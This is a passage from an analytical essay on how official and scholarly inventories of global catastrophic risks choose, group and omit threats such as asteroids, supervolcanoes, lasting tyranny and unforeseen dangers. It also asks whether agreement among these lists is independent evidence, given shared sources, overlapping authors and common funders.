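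Grouping several threats into one entry can make individual threats hard to see. The World Economic Forum puts asteroid strikes in the same entry as earthquakes, volcanoes, tsunamis and solar flares. Business leaders in Japan ranked this entry third among the biggest threats to their country, but they were surely thinking of earthquakes and tsunamis, so the ranking doesn't measure their concern about asteroids.

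Inventories seem more likely to keep a threat if an institution is already responsible for it. Astronomers track asteroids, and the UN has arrangements for coordinating a response to them. Supervolcanoes have nothing comparable. In 2026 the Global Challenges Foundation kept asteroids on its list and dropped supervolcanoes, although supereruptions are several hundred times as frequent as impacts large enough to devastate the whole world.

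The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* argues that no government has made a holistic or systematic effort to understand these risks. Expert assessments will achieve little if no official has the time and skills to use them. The 2022 US law partly addresses this by naming the officials who must produce an assessment.

### Dangers outside the usual eight

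Some threats, such as lasting tyranny, appear in scholarly lists but rarely in official ones. Ord includes it, as does the Global Priorities Project in a section on global totalitarianism, and the 2024 horizon scan warns of surveillance states that become impossible to escape. The World Economic Forum lists censorship and surveillance, but defines this risk as an infringement of rights rather than a political system that could last indefinitely.

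The horizon scan also found dangers that make other disasters harder to handle. One is the declining ability of indebted and distrusted states to provide basic services. Another is the severe heat that 2 to 3°C of warming would bring to the tropics, where half of humanity lives. Both would be easy to leave out of an inventory of hazards because neither is a sudden event with an obvious death toll.

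Official lists also tend to omit dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Survey respondents can't sensibly rate an unknown risk, and departments can't write a scenario for one. Ord, however, included such dangers and considered unforeseen human causes as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

A list compiled by a small group can omit even well-known threats. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, worked with 30 government experts from 20 countries to identify 13 emerging critical risks. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, disinformation was prominent among them, but AI and cyberwar were missing. The chart links one-off surveys like this to groupthink and the loss of unusual suggestions.

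### Whether agreement is independent evidence

Agreement is good evidence when many people reach the same conclusion separately, but much weaker evidence when they have read one another's work. Suppose a compiler working alone has a 20% chance of listing a threat that doesn't deserve a place. Five such compilers would all list it only about once in 3,000 cases. If each of the last four instead has a 50% chance of copying the first compiler's decision and otherwise judges alone, the chance that all five list it rises to 2.6%, about 80 times as high.

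The inventories borrow from one another, and both the UN and Sepasspour worked from earlier reports. All eight of Sepasspour's risks appear in Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015), a news report on the twelve risks in a study that the Global Challenges Foundation published with Oxford researchers. The other four were nanotechnology, the collapse of the global system, bad global governance and uncertain risks. The foundation's *Annual Report* (2023) still had a list very close to Sepasspour's, with biological and chemical warfare in place of biotechnology.

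Borrowing a method can improve an inventory, but it may also carry over the method's omissions. *April 2026 Updates* (2026) welcomes the use of the Swiss method in Australia as a sign that good national assessments can inspire others.

Jehn and colleagues provide the best evidence on how closely connected the scholars are. They began with 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and found that annual output had grown from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A small group of authors wrote many of the articles, and most of the research is done in the US and the UK. As the subject spread into other disciplines, researchers in most of them still cited the same foundational works.

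Some of the same people also worked on several of the inventories. Florian Jehn, who led that study, writes Existential Crunch and took part in the 2024 horizon scan. Lalitha Sundaram of Cambridge co-wrote both the study and the UN disaster-risk office's hazard screening. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means five publications may represent far fewer than five separate judgements.

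Researchers can cite the same works and still assess threats independently. Jehn and colleagues think researchers probably cite the foundational works for their definitions. Someone who borrows a definition of existential risk can still reach their own view about volcanoes. Experts may also agree because the evidence is clear.

The hazard screening by Stauffer and colleagues is a better test because it started from a general catalogue of hazards, not a list of catastrophes. Only three of its ten hazards match Sepasspour's eight: nuclear weapons, pandemics and volcanic aerosols. The two lists contain fifteen distinct threats, so the overlap is 20%, or 33% counting AI and climate change, which the researchers discussed as drivers. Some of this difference comes from the catalogue, which divides hazards more finely. Even so, the overlap is far below the 75% between Sepasspour and the American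 assessment.

People who work closely together may share values as well as sources. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp ask how researchers can avoid building their own assumptions into analyses that affect people who don't share them. They also note that philanthropists have given the field hundreds of millions of dollars. A common funder could influence which threats have enough researchers to produce chapters and conferences, and eventually which threats other inventories list, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

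The physical evidence on asteroids would be just as strong if only one inventory included them. Rankings of AI and engineered pandemics depend much more on expert judgement, so a new list adds little unless its compilers explain how they reached their conclusions and which earlier lists they used.
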